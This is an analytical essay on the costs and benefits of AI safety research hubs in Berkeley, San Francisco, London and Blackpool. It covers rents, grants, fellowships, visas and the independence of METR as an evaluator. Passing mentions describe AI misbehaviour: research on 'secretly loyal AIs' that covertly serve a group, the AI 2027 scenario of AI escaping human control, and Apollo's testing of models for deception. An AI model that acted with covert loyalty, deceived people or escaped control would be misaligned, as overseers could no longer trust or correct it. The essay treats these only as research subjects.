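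Feedback should be quicker too. A researcher with a doubtful result can ask an expert in the same office and get an opinion in five minutes. From another city, the same question needs a scheduled call, and many questions are too small to justify one, so a remote researcher may spend a week on something a colleague would have talked them out of. Joe Kwon, an Astra fellow quoted by Constellation in April 2026, credits comments from people there with helping him write a research agenda on secretly loyal AIs, which covertly serve one person or group. He might have got equally good comments by email, but probably fewer of them.

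FAR.AI published 12 papers in 2024, but they came from its own research programme, whose researchers would have worked together in any city. Papers by people from different member organisations who met at FAR Labs would be much better evidence of its value.

Constellation's best figure is for hiring. More than 80% of the first Astra fellows now work full time in AI safety, at places such as Redwood, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The fellowship plausibly helped them get these jobs, because employers learn more about someone from a few months of working together than from an interview. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, during his fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood and now runs a team there.

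But Constellation chose these people because they were promising and wanted to work in the field, so many would have found such a job anyway. Suppose 60% would have. Astra would then have added one researcher for every five fellows, and at today's rates each additional researcher would have cost between $210,000 and $585,000 in stipends and computing. That might still be a good price, but the estimate depends entirely on the 60%, which is invented. Constellation could get a real figure by choosing among borderline applicants at random, then comparing the careers of those it accepted and rejected two years later.

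Even then, the result would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, which includes a mentor and a salary as well as a desk. MATS and other fellowships offer mentors in other buildings and cities. To learn what the office adds, Constellation would have to compare fellows who worked there with similar fellows who had the same mentors but worked elsewhere.

Shared staff are a more mundane benefit, and easier to believe in. In 2025 FAR Labs advertised for a manager to order catering, deal with cleaners, fit out offices and look after visitors, for $90,000 to $125,000 a year. Divided among 40 members, that is $2,250 to $3,125 each. A nonprofit of five people that hired its own manager at that salary would pay at least $18,000 per person. In practice it hires nobody, and its researchers do the work themselves. But a shared office in Pittsburgh would save researchers as much time as one in Berkeley,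 and its manager would probably cost less.

Members still handle some administration themselves. Constellation won't do the accounts for teams in the Founders Residency or act as their fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives grants on behalf of a project without charitable status.

Introductions to funders are harder to provide elsewhere. Of the 34 mentors listed for Astra's strategy and governance stream, 13 work at Coefficient Giving. A fellow who spends five months around them learns what grantmakers want, and the grantmakers learn how good the fellow is, which should lead to better grants. It may also lead grantmakers to favor people they happen to know. Constellation gives no total for the money its residents have raised. Even a large total would be weak evidence of Constellation's value, since a funder with a fixed budget would have given the same money to somebody else.

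The best single example in Constellation's favor is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control within a few years. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, started the scenario there and later co-founded the AI Futures Project with him. They call Astra "a really important program" for them. Kokotajlo was already well known for his forecasts and might have found collaborators without Astra, but probably not these two at that time. *AI 2027* is also only one project from the first group of fellows, chosen as an example because it succeeded.

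### Newcomers on the outside

Someone who moves to Berkeley hoping to enter the field pays Berkeley rents but cannot walk into either office. Despite living nearby, they may never join the lunches or meet the experts and grantmakers there.

Both offices host visitors. FAR Labs lets them visit free for up to four weeks. Constellation pays for its visiting fellows' housing, which is worth $14,000 to $17,000 over six months at the price of a Berkeley one-bedroom. It also asks applicants to mention money problems, and may arrange a paid place or help them find a grant.

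This works well for an established researcher from London or Toronto but badly for a beginner, who has no full-time safety job to bring along. Astra is the main way in for beginners. Constellation doesn't generally require applicants to have safety experience, but for the strategy and governance stream it looks for people who have already engaged with the field, and it hopes to attract graduates of other fellowships, among others. A person with no contacts may therefore need to complete one selective programme to have a good chance of getting into the next.

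Being selective is defensible. Bhatt has called Constellation the place with the highest density of AI safety talent in the world, and an office that admitted everyone would soon lose that density. Experienced researchers would spend their lunches explaining the basics and eventually eat elsewhere, leaving beginners without experienced people to learn from.

If that is right, though, a newcomer would do better to apply from wherever they live and move to Berkeley only after being accepted. An established researcher may not need to move at all. With the Visiting Fellowship, they could spend six months of every two years at Constellation, in housing it pays for, and live in Pittsburgh, for example, the rest of the time.

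## Mox in San Francisco, and the value of being near the AI companies

Constellation and FAR Labs are in Berkeley, while Anthropic and OpenAI are across the bay in San Francisco. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, a nonprofit through which donors fund charitable projects, used to sit in traffic on the Bay Bridge and wonder why all the safety hubs were in Berkeley. He writes in *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF* (2025) that he asked leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy, and nobody had a good answer. They agreed that San Francisco should have a hub too and hoped somebody else would set it up.

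Chen opened Mox in February 2025 in a building on Mission Street, where it now has 40,000 square feet on four floors. Its members include safety researchers, startup founders, and effective altruists working on other causes, such as animal welfare. Mox has published its monthly revenue and expenses, so its costs are easier to work out than Constellation's.

### What a place at Mox costs

In its first year Mox spent at a rate of about $1.2 million a year. By early 2026 its expenses had risen to about $130,000 a month, or $1.56 million a year. It had 183 members, but only 50 to 80 people came in on a typical day, and it had room for at least 300 desks. The cost per person depends heavily on which of these numbers one divides by:

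| Yearly cost divided by | First year | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 desks | $4,000 | $5,200 |
| 183 members | $6,600 | $8,500 |
| 80 daily users | $15,000 | $19,500 |
| 50 daily users | $24,000 | $31,200 |

*An incubator & community space in SF*, Mox's appeal for donations, says that Mox's cost per member compares well with Constellation's. That cost also looks far lower than the $22,900 to $28,600 per member at FAR Labs, but at least half of Mox's members are absent on a typical day. If most FAR Labs members come in every day, it is fairer to compare FAR Labs' cost per member with Mox's cost per daily user, and those are about the same. FAR Labs also gives its members lunch and dinner.

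Even that comparison is a little unfair to Mox, because its spending also paid for much of the work behind 377 events, and many of the people who attended never use a desk. Another 144 people from partner organisations can work there free twice a month.

Mox's building is cheap. Mox expected to spend $1.5 million in 2026, with 40% going to staff and 30% to rent and utilities. That 30% is about $450,000, or $11 a square foot. The Lightcone Offices, in Berkeley, paid nearly twice as much in rent alone and had fewer members. So an office can cost less in San Francisco than in Berkeley, although homes in San Francisco cost far more.

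### Covering the costs

In 2025, Chen proposed three yearly budgets for Mox. The smallest, $1.6 million, would have paid for two floors and about 150 members. The middle one was about $2 million. With the largest, $3.6 million, Mox would have taken all four floors, served about 350 members and built housing for around 100 people.

Mox raised $550,000, about a third of the smallest budget. This was within the range Chen had expected, which was for donations to cover only 20% to 50% of expenses, or $320,000 to $800,000 of that budget. Mox also earned about $600,000 from members and customers in its first year. Together, these nearly covered the $1.2 million it spent. That spending got it all four floors and more members than were promised under the smallest budget.

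But few outsiders contributed. Craig Falls gave $250,000, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, gave $60,000. Most of the rest seems to have come from Manifund itself.

By early 2026, Mox's revenue was about $100,000 a month, which covered 77% of its expenses, about twice the share that Constellation's revenue covered in 2023. Donors had to find the remaining $360,000 or so a year, or $4,500 to $7,200 per daily user, while FAR.AI had to find at least $14,000 for each member of FAR Labs. Mox is cheaper for donors partly because some of its rent comes from ordinary tech startups. In a comment on the appeal, Chen wrote that the team spends much of its time "chasing random opportunities to pay our bills".

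Mox asked donors for $450,000 for 2026. An anonymous donor offered to match the first $100,000, which Mox raised by 13 March. It reached the full $450,000 three days later. Mox had also hoped to raise $1.2 million by June for fellowships and building work, but has not reported getting that much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later added $20,000.

Mox aimed to cover its costs from revenue by the end of 2026. It expected revenue to grow by $10,000 to $15,000 a month for three to six months, while expenses settled at $150,000 to $160,000 a month. At the slow end of that forecast, monthly revenue would reach only $130,000, leaving a loss of at least $20,000 a month, while at the fast end it would reach $190,000, leaving a surplus of at least $30,000. Mox's forecast of $1.5 million in costs for the year looks too low, since spending at the early-2026 rate would exceed that. Its published monthly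 accounts end in January 2026, and it has not announced that it is breaking even.

### What being nearby is supposed to bring

In a comment on the appeal, Joel Becker, a METR researcher who lives with two of Mox's leaders, said the case for a safety office in San Francisco is obvious, because good work often comes out of meeting in person and the city is the centre of AI development. He thinks Constellation should move there too. Chen agreed, but said his conversations with people at Constellation suggested it was unlikely to move soon, if ever.

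One benefit is early information. Employees of AI companies use new models before anyone else and know which safety problems come up in practice, so a researcher who talks to them may avoid spending months on a question the companies have already answered. For example, research scholars at Anthropic presented a paper on misalignment at Mox before they published it, while researchers elsewhere had to wait for publication.

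Company employees have to keep the most valuable facts confidential, which limits what anyone can learn this way. Sharing an office can also spread ideas to the wrong people. When Mox was hoping to rent space to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a small donor named Chris Leong objected. Former Epoch staff had founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, and Leong feared that Epoch's people might use ideas they picked up in the office to speed up AI. Chen replied that Epoch and Mechanize had both gone elsewhere, but that he would have been happy to work with them.

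Collaboration is easier to observe than information. Mox hosted a hackathon for METR at which about 300 people took part in a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Becker thought there was about a 50% chance that it would not have happened without Mox. But Becker thought the event turned out not to be very helpful, and blamed METR for that.

An office near the companies might also influence the people who work at them. Engineers may take a risk more seriously if they know somebody who studies it. Leong argued that attitudes in the Bay Area are easier to change than those of the whole country and could still have a large effect on how AI develops. This is plausible but very hard to measure, and a count of events doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

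Another reason to be in San Francisco is hiring. The UK AI Security Institute, based in London, decided to open a second office there. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives hiring more top talent as the first reason, followed by closer work with its American counterpart and the wider research community. San Francisco salaries are high for a government body, so the institute presumably expected to find people there who would not move to London.

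Mox itself has had little success with company employees. Chen originally pitched it as a "weekend office" for people from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, but Mox admits in a planning note for 2026 that it is not doing a great job of this. Its building is fairly central, but in a run-down area and not within walking distance of many of the companies. It also has far fewer AI safety offices than Constellation, and Mox asks in the note how much more it offers than WeWork.

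Chen attributed such failures to a shortage of money, the lack of anyone on the team who knew the companies' staff well, and some avoidable mistakes. Becker had pointed out that the team could simply hold happy hours for the staff. Mox's experience shows that a San Francisco address is not enough, but it does not refute the case for being nearby, because a better-funded office a few streets from Anthropic might do well where Mox did not.

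Berkeley is probably too far for casual visits, though. A commenter on Chen's original proposal said that people travel between the two cities less than one might expect. Seldon Lab, which trains founders of AI safety startups, ran two programmes at Mox and valued being able to set up quickly in San Francisco instead of defaulting to Berkeley.

Mox also has to decide what it wants from the companies. Its planning note suggests bringing their employees together with safety researchers, but also building an "independent counterweight" to the companies, which might include organising protests. Doing both in the same building would be difficult, because an Anthropic engineer, for example, may not want to spend time beside people planning a protest outside Anthropic's office.

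### METR stays in Berkeley

According to the same note, METR was thinking about moving to the Financial District to be very close to the major AI companies. Mox considered sharing space with METR or opening an event venue nearby.

METR seems to have stayed in Berkeley. Its June job listings (METR, 2026) describe it as working out of Constellation's offices downtown. In August, it advertised another on-site job in Berkeley, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. As of November, its profile on the job board 4 Day Week, *METR*, still described its work as mostly in person in downtown Berkeley. METR has not announced an office in San Francisco.

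Instead, METR has sent people into the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. This is much better than meeting Anthropic's employees at lunch, because they have permission to talk. Most of METR's roughly 35 staff can keep working in Berkeley.

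METR had already learned a lot without desks at the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Google and Meta have their headquarters well south of San Francisco, so an office in the Financial District would not have been close to them anyway.

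Some reviews need even less. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, which they could have read in any city. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

Deeper access led to more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The October agreement lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Still, when an evaluator has seen more than it can publish, readers have to take more on trust, so the evaluator's independence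 matters more.

### The case for keeping a distance

That independence is now a public question because policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators, as CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should not, for instance, own shares in the company.

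Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails this test for social as well as financial reasons. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Constellation, where it works, hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside banks, but Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

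Becker's comment on the Mox appeal shows how closely connected people in these circles are. Becker lives with Chen and had planned to give $20,000 to $40,000 to Manifund or Mox, but decided against it because the gift might create a conflict of interest later. So although people in these circles have many conflicts of interest, they do take some care over them.

METR's published work is some evidence that friendship has not stopped it from criticizing AI companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR had received non-public material from the company and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. But criticism of one argument in one report did Anthropic little harm, and nobody knows how METR would act if its findings threatened a major release.

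METR also takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it accepts free use of their models. Gyges thinks this free use is worth millions of dollars and compromises METR as well.

Moving probably wouldn't help much. Researchers who moved to Pittsburgh would keep their old friends, and Gyges's other complaints, such as METR's small staff and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, would apply in any city. Distance would mostly affect new employees, who would make fewer friends at the companies. METR could instead do what Gyges suggests and pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost much less than relocating. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

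Being near the AI companies also makes it easier for them to hire a nonprofit's staff. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 for a research job in Berkeley. For a nonprofit that would otherwise pay $200,000, matching even the bottom of that range would add $86,000 a year. Raising the same person's pay to cover Berkeley rent instead of Pittsburgh rent would take only $19,000 to $30,000. Competition for staff can therefore cost a technical organisation several times as much as higher rents do.

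Location accounts for only part of that. But a researcher in Berkeley can join Anthropic or OpenAI by changing their commute, while one in Pittsburgh usually has to move, and may have a partner with a job in Pittsburgh. People can leave a company for a nonprofit just as easily, and METR's staff now include Rif A. Saurous, who was a researcher at Google for many years.

Not every departure is a loss to AI safety. Constellation counts jobs at Anthropic among its fellows' successes, and someone who leaves a nonprofit for a company's safety team may do more good there. But the nonprofit still has to find and train a replacement, and its work on that person's project may stop in the meantime.

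## LISA and the MATS fellowship in London

Researchers can be near the AI companies without living in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have offices there. In September 2023 a small group, several of them from the MATS fellowship, opened the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in the city. MATS runs the same programme in Berkeley and London, which makes it the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two hubs.

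### The case for London

In an early fundraising appeal, LISA called London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. That advantage was smaller in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI took its first dedicated space in London only in 2026, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised it on the lease. The 88,500-square-foot office is in King's Cross. Anthropic has taken 158,000 square feet for a London headquarters, according to CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic*.

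A safety researcher would learn little about new models from a sales team, so the work the companies' staff do in London matters more than the size of their offices. OpenAI's office will house sales and support staff as well as researchers. But its London researchers will "own key components" of its work on frontier models, according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026).

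LISA's second argument was that many researchers and software engineers in London wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. This argument is stronger than the first because it holds even if Berkeley is the better place to do research. Someone who is going to stay in London already pays London rent, so the only extra expense of giving them colleagues is a desk. The argument does not justify asking a researcher in a cheaper British town to move to London.

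LISA's third argument concerned the government. It cited the UK AI Security Institute and the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted, and noted that policymakers and researchers in London are within 30 minutes of one another. The institute has since grown from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to CAIF, a research funder that recruited its chief executive from the institute.

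Some people thought the institute might make LISA redundant. Fox, Brzozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, replied that the institute focuses on evaluating the most capable models, while LISA would house more fundamental research. They also pointed out that Apollo Research, a LISA resident that tests models for deception, was already a partner of the institute.

They were most worried about what happens to people after their training. More good researchers finish MATS or a relevant PhD than existing organisations can hire, and those who carry on alone lose motivation and have nobody to challenge their ideas. They also spend time on legal paperwork before they can receive a grant. LISA was meant to keep such people in the field until they found a job or started an organisation.

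London's advantages are also making it more expensive. AI companies leased more than 700,000 square feet of offices there in the first half of 2026, more than double their total for all of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026). In the second quarter they took up to a third of the office space let in central London. Their employees will also need homes, which could push up rents as it has in San Francisco.

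### What LISA costs

LISA offered donors three yearly budgets for an office with room for 120 researchers:

| Budget | What it would pay for | Per year | Per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | LISA's staff and a minimal office | $1.22 million | $10,200 |
| Core | The same, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million | $19,000 |
| Core and fellowships | The same, plus ten research fellows | $3.74 million | $31,200 |

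LISA described the first budget as about $10,000 per researcher, but it divided by the number of places, whether or not they were filled. With a third of the places empty, the cost would be about $15,000 per researcher. LISA's figure is less than half of what FAR Labs cost per member, but the gap would be smaller if LISA had empty places.

The basic budget also probably leaves out part of the cost of the office. A subsidy is a discount for members, so it shouldn't add $1.06 million to the spending of an office that already has 120 places. Most likely, members would have paid that money under the basic budget and donors under the core one. If so, the full cost of the office was about $19,000 a place, close to the $18,000 per member at the Lightcone Offices. LISA offered a more detailed budget only on request.

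The largest budget is also puzzling because it rises by $1.46 million, while ten fellows at LISA's figure of roughly $100,000 each would cost about $1 million.

LISA charges long-term residents rates that depend on their circumstances, and hosts a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Fox and colleagues promised that nobody doing leading safety research would be excluded for lack of money. Residents get 24-hour access to desks, lunch and dinner, and help with immigration and accommodation. LISA also planned to act as a fiscal sponsor for new organisations, which Constellation won't do.

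LISA's two directors decided on admissions together with the heads of the resident organisations. That gave them more expert advice than the Lightcone founders had when they struggled to decide who belonged in their office. It also let existing residents choose their neighbours, who might be competing with them for the same grants.

#### Grants and accounts

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy made one grant of $237,000 for general support and another of £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years for the shared office. In July 2024 it added £563,600 (about $739,000). The largest grant, of £1.268 million (about $1.65 million), followed in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025).

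The four grants total about $3.4 million, which is less than LISA's largest one-year budget and 15% of Constellation's three grants combined. The March 2025 grant would have covered LISA's basic budget for a year, or 72% of its core budget, so LISA needed members' fees or other donors for anything beyond the basic budget.

LISA seems to have put its own fellowships aside. When it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it described the shared office as its main project and listed several fellowships that other organisations ran there, but none of its own. It also wanted the new chief executive to find more donors and develop other sources of revenue.

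The same advertisement gives a little evidence of what staff cost in London. LISA offered a chief executive £95,000 to £125,000, or about $123,000 to $162,000 at the exchange rate of the March grant, with more for an exceptional candidate. That year, FAR Labs offered up to $125,000 for someone to manage its office in Berkeley. The jobs are different, but a charity in London could evidently advertise for a chief executive at a salary not far above what one in Berkeley would pay an office manager.

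LISA's first accounts, which run to 30 June 2024, do not report income or spending, so they can't be used to work out what a place actually costs. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd* summarises them. LISA had five employees and £517,020 in total assets, or £303,040 after liabilities. Only £25,770 of the total was cash in the bank, enough for about ten days on the basic budget. Most of the rest was probably grants it had yet to receive, along with deposits and equipment.

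LISA became a registered charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Its accounts for the year to June 2025, which were due by the end of March 2026, should be more useful because a charity of its size has to publish its income and spending.

#### The move to King's Cross

LISA has agreed to take 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building in King's Cross and expects to move in during 2027, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). The new space is twice the size of Mox and almost as large as OpenAI's London office. At 150 square feet per person, it would hold nearly 550 people, more than four times as many as the early budgets allowed for.

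If each place still cost $19,000, the full building would cost about $10.4 million a year, three times the total of the four grants. La Vie Zine gives neither the rent nor the source of the money. LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, says it has outgrown its current space and wants room for organisations "that do not exist yet", but the building would be very expensive per researcher if it were half empty.

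On the other hand, the move may settle whether employees of AI companies would use a shared office close to their own, a question Mox left open. LISA will be within walking distance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so if their staff still don't come, distance was probably not the reason.

GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, opened a London office in 2025 and experimented with offering shared workspace there.

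### What LISA counts as results

Besides Apollo Research, LISA has housed Leap Labs, which studies how models work internally, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. ARENA, which teaches the technical skills of safety research, also takes place there, as do fellowships such as LASR Labs and Pivotal Research. By early 2025 the office also hosted researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities.

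This shows that people wanted to work at LISA, which matters for a new office, but not that LISA created these organisations or made them more productive. Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot all existed before it opened, and would presumably have rented desks elsewhere in London.

LISA also lists five papers, some of them influential, by authors who worked mainly from its office. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* helped popularise a method of breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. *The Reversal Curse* found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require knowing "B is A". The other three are *Copy Suppression*, *How to Catch an AI Liar* and *Taken out of context*.

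But all five came out in September or October 2023, within weeks of LISA's opening, so most of the work must predate it. They are evidence that London already had good researchers. At least one does have a connection with LISA. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall, who co-wrote *Copy Suppression*, used the office during their MATS fellowship.

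Residents have also gone on to safety jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK institute and several universities, though LISA doesn't say how many. It mostly admits people who already have a record of good research or a convincing reference. As with Constellation's fellows, many would have found such jobs without LISA. LISA counts moves to AI companies as successes, but argues that a shared office is still necessary because the companies neglect many lines of research.

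The individual examples are more persuasive than the list. According to LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, the leader of one member organisation met its first full-time researcher in the office and later hired them. Joseph Miller, then an engineer at FAR, was trying to extend a paper by Conmy and could ask Conmy questions directly while visiting LISA. He also discussed autoencoders with Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper on them. Miller says these conversations improved his work.

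LISA naturally chose testimonials that praised it, and residents who gained nothing had less reason to write one. One testimonial came from Adam Gleave, the head of FAR, who was impressed by the number of talented junior researchers and later became a LISA trustee. LISA planned to review its residents' impact regularly, and donors would learn much more from those reviews than from testimonials if LISA published them.

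### The same fellowship in two cities

MATS gives its fellows the same terms in Berkeley and London. From January 2027 they will receive $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, or $19,200, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS also pays for travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners.

MATS changed its funding terms between the summer and autumn of 2026. The summer programme offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, about $11,500 in total, and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, about $18,500 in total.

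MATS pays for its fellows' housing, so higher rents in an expensive city fall on MATS. A one-bedroom flat in Berkeley costs between $6,300 and $8,000 for 12 weeks at ordinary rents, although short lets may cost more. At ordinary rents, even free housing in London would save MATS an amount equal to less than a third of the $27,000 it spent on each summer fellow's stipend and computing. London housing is far from free, so the real difference must be much smaller, and rent gives MATS little reason to prefer either city.

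Where MATS fellows work depends mostly on their mentor's preference. For summer 2026, they could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Fellows who choose London usually do so to be near their mentor or because they would rather work in Britain. Most fellows go to Berkeley, as they did in summer 2025, when MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

Mentors have a slightly surprising amount of influence, given that MATS guarantees only an hour a week with them, which is easy to arrange by video. MATS says that much of the benefit comes from daily contact with other fellows and nearby safety researchers. If that is right, a fellow with a mentor in London might sometimes still do better in Berkeley, where there are more of both. But a mentor who works in the same building can give far more than the guaranteed hour, and fellows presumably hope for that.

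MATS tends to reinforce existing hubs because mentors live near their employers, fellows go where the mentors are, and some fellows stay for a 6-to-12-month extension or a job. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, for which MATS arranges a stipend, housing and computing resources. They can work from Berkeley, London, Washington or, with their mentor's support, remotely.

MATS as a whole had supported 446 fellows by the time it advertised the summer 2026 programme. About 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation. Two of those organisations, Apollo and Leap Labs, settled at LISA. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has said that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

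However, MATS doesn't break these figures down by city or give separate costs for Berkeley and London. Even if it did, a simple comparison would be misleading because fellows in London have different mentors, and a fellow with a DeepMind mentor may be more likely to get a job at DeepMind in either city.

MATS could make a better comparison. Some fellows plan to work in Berkeley but go to London because they don't get a visa in time. Visa problems probably have little to do with research ability, so MATS could compare these fellows with fellows with the same mentors who did reach Berkeley. Each cohort may have only a few such cases, but MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so the sample would grow. If the two groups did equally well, the larger hub would look much less important for beginners.

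### Visas

About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. MATS provides J-1 exchange visas for those going to Berkeley. Fellows on a J-1 have to take part full time, while others can sometimes arrange to work 20 hours a week.

MATS says it can probably offer a place in London to anyone who has trouble getting a US visa, but it gives no visa support for London. This fallback therefore works well for British citizens and others who can already work in Britain, but poorly for, for example, an Indian researcher in Bangalore, who may have to take part remotely. LISA claims that Britain's immigration rules favoured London as a site for MATS. The rules may be more favourable, but someone who needs a visa for either country will currently find it easier to join MATS in Berkeley.

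For permanent jobs, by contrast, an American employer usually hires a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, and most companies have to enter an annual lottery for one. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery, so a safety nonprofit that qualifies can apply at any time of year. In September 2025, however, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for 12 months, and employers exempt from the lottery were not exempt from the payment. Employers now have to check whether it still applies before they make an offer.

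An H-1B normally lasts three years initially, so the payment works out to $33,000 a year, slightly more than the difference in rent between San Francisco and Pittsburgh. An employer in Pittsburgh would owe it too, so it is a reason to hire in London or Toronto, but not to move from the Bay Area to a cheaper American city.

Researchers with an outstanding record may qualify for an O-1 visa, which avoids both the lottery and the payment, but few people who have just finished a fellowship would. Former fellows who held a J-1 may also have to spend two years in their home country before they can switch to an H-1B.

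In Britain, an employer needs a licence to sponsor a skilled worker and must pay at least a minimum salary. The government raised the usual minimum to £41,700 in July 2025. Experienced technical researchers can generally expect to earn more than that, but the minimum may rule out some junior posts. Fees for a three-year visa are several thousand pounds. Small organisations often avoid sponsorship. LISA asked candidates for chief executive to have an unrestricted right to work in Britain already, although it said it might sponsor the right person.

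Researchers with a strong record can instead apply for a Global Talent visa, which doesn't require a job offer and lets them work for themselves. This suits independent researchers on grants, who have no employer to sponsor them. London can be the cheaper hub for them, and for anyone an American nonprofit would have to pay $100,000 to bring in, even if rents there are no lower than in Berkeley.

### Leaving London

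People also move from London to the Bay Area. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, where he was research director and then chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls the job his favourite to date, but announces that he is moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons. He will start a nonprofit there to work on alignment and continue to advise the institute.

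His account supports much of the case for London. He describes close contact with senior officials and says the institute's research feeds unusually directly into policy. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, in which AI companies promised to manage severe risks. He also thinks the usual difficulties of working in government have eased, and he is encouraging other experienced researchers to take over his job.

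When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical work he cared about would go better inside an AI company, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some experiments need a company's largest training runs or full access to its best models, but he thinks habit and groupthink have led the companies' safety teams to pursue a narrow range of strategies. Independent organisations could try the others, and this argument doesn't depend on their being in California.

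Irving is moving for his family, so his departure isn't evidence that research goes better in the Bay Area. It does show that an institution has little control over where its senior people live. LISA hoped to benefit from researchers whose families kept them in London, but Irving is leaving London because of his. The UK institute's decision to open an office in San Francisco may help it keep a few such people, or hire some who would never have moved to London.

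Founders often base a new nonprofit where they already live, without comparing rents first. Irving could still recruit some of his staff in London, where he knows the institute's researchers and LISA will soon have several hundred places to fill.

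## CEEALAR in Blackpool and the case for cheap towns

LISA gives desks and colleagues to people who can already pay London rents. CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool, provides housing as well as desks. Blackpool is a seaside resort in north-west England, three to four hours from London by train. Greg Colbourn founded the charity in 2018 as the EA (effective altruism) Hotel, after buying a 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000. He estimated that charging each person only about £45 a month in rent would give a 7% return on that price.

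The hotel is now the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, or CEEALAR. It has expanded into the building next door and could host up to 30 people in September 2024, according to CEEALAR's *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*, though it usually hosts 15 to 20. In 2023 between a third and a half of its guests were working on AI safety. Its subsidised places are now mainly for people working on AI safety or other risks of global catastrophe.

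### What a place costs

Subsidised residents pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on what they can afford, and the price includes vegan food. CEEALAR admits them for up to six weeks and can extend the stay to a year. It doesn't ask for credentials, and it gives some residents a stipend.

In November 2025 CEEALAR published a budget of £270,000 for 2026. CEEALAR supports about 20 people at a time, so a place costs £13,500 ($17,750) a year. In the same appeal, CEEALAR gave its funding gap for 2026 as £330,000, or about 90% of the budget, which implies a budget of roughly £367,000. Adding the £30,000 it wanted for urgent roof repairs to the £270,000 gives only £300,000. CEEALAR also hoped to build up its reserves, so some of the gap may have been money to save, but it did not explain why the two budget figures differ.

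Open Charities' *Centre For Enabling Ea Learning & Research* lists what CEEALAR really spent in earlier years:

| | Total | Per resident, if there were 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent, year to October 2023 | £196,162 | £9,800 |
| Spent, year to October 2024 | £165,577 | £8,300 |
| Stated budget for 2026 | £270,000 | £13,500 |
| Budget for 2026 implied by the funding gap | £367,000 | £18,300 |

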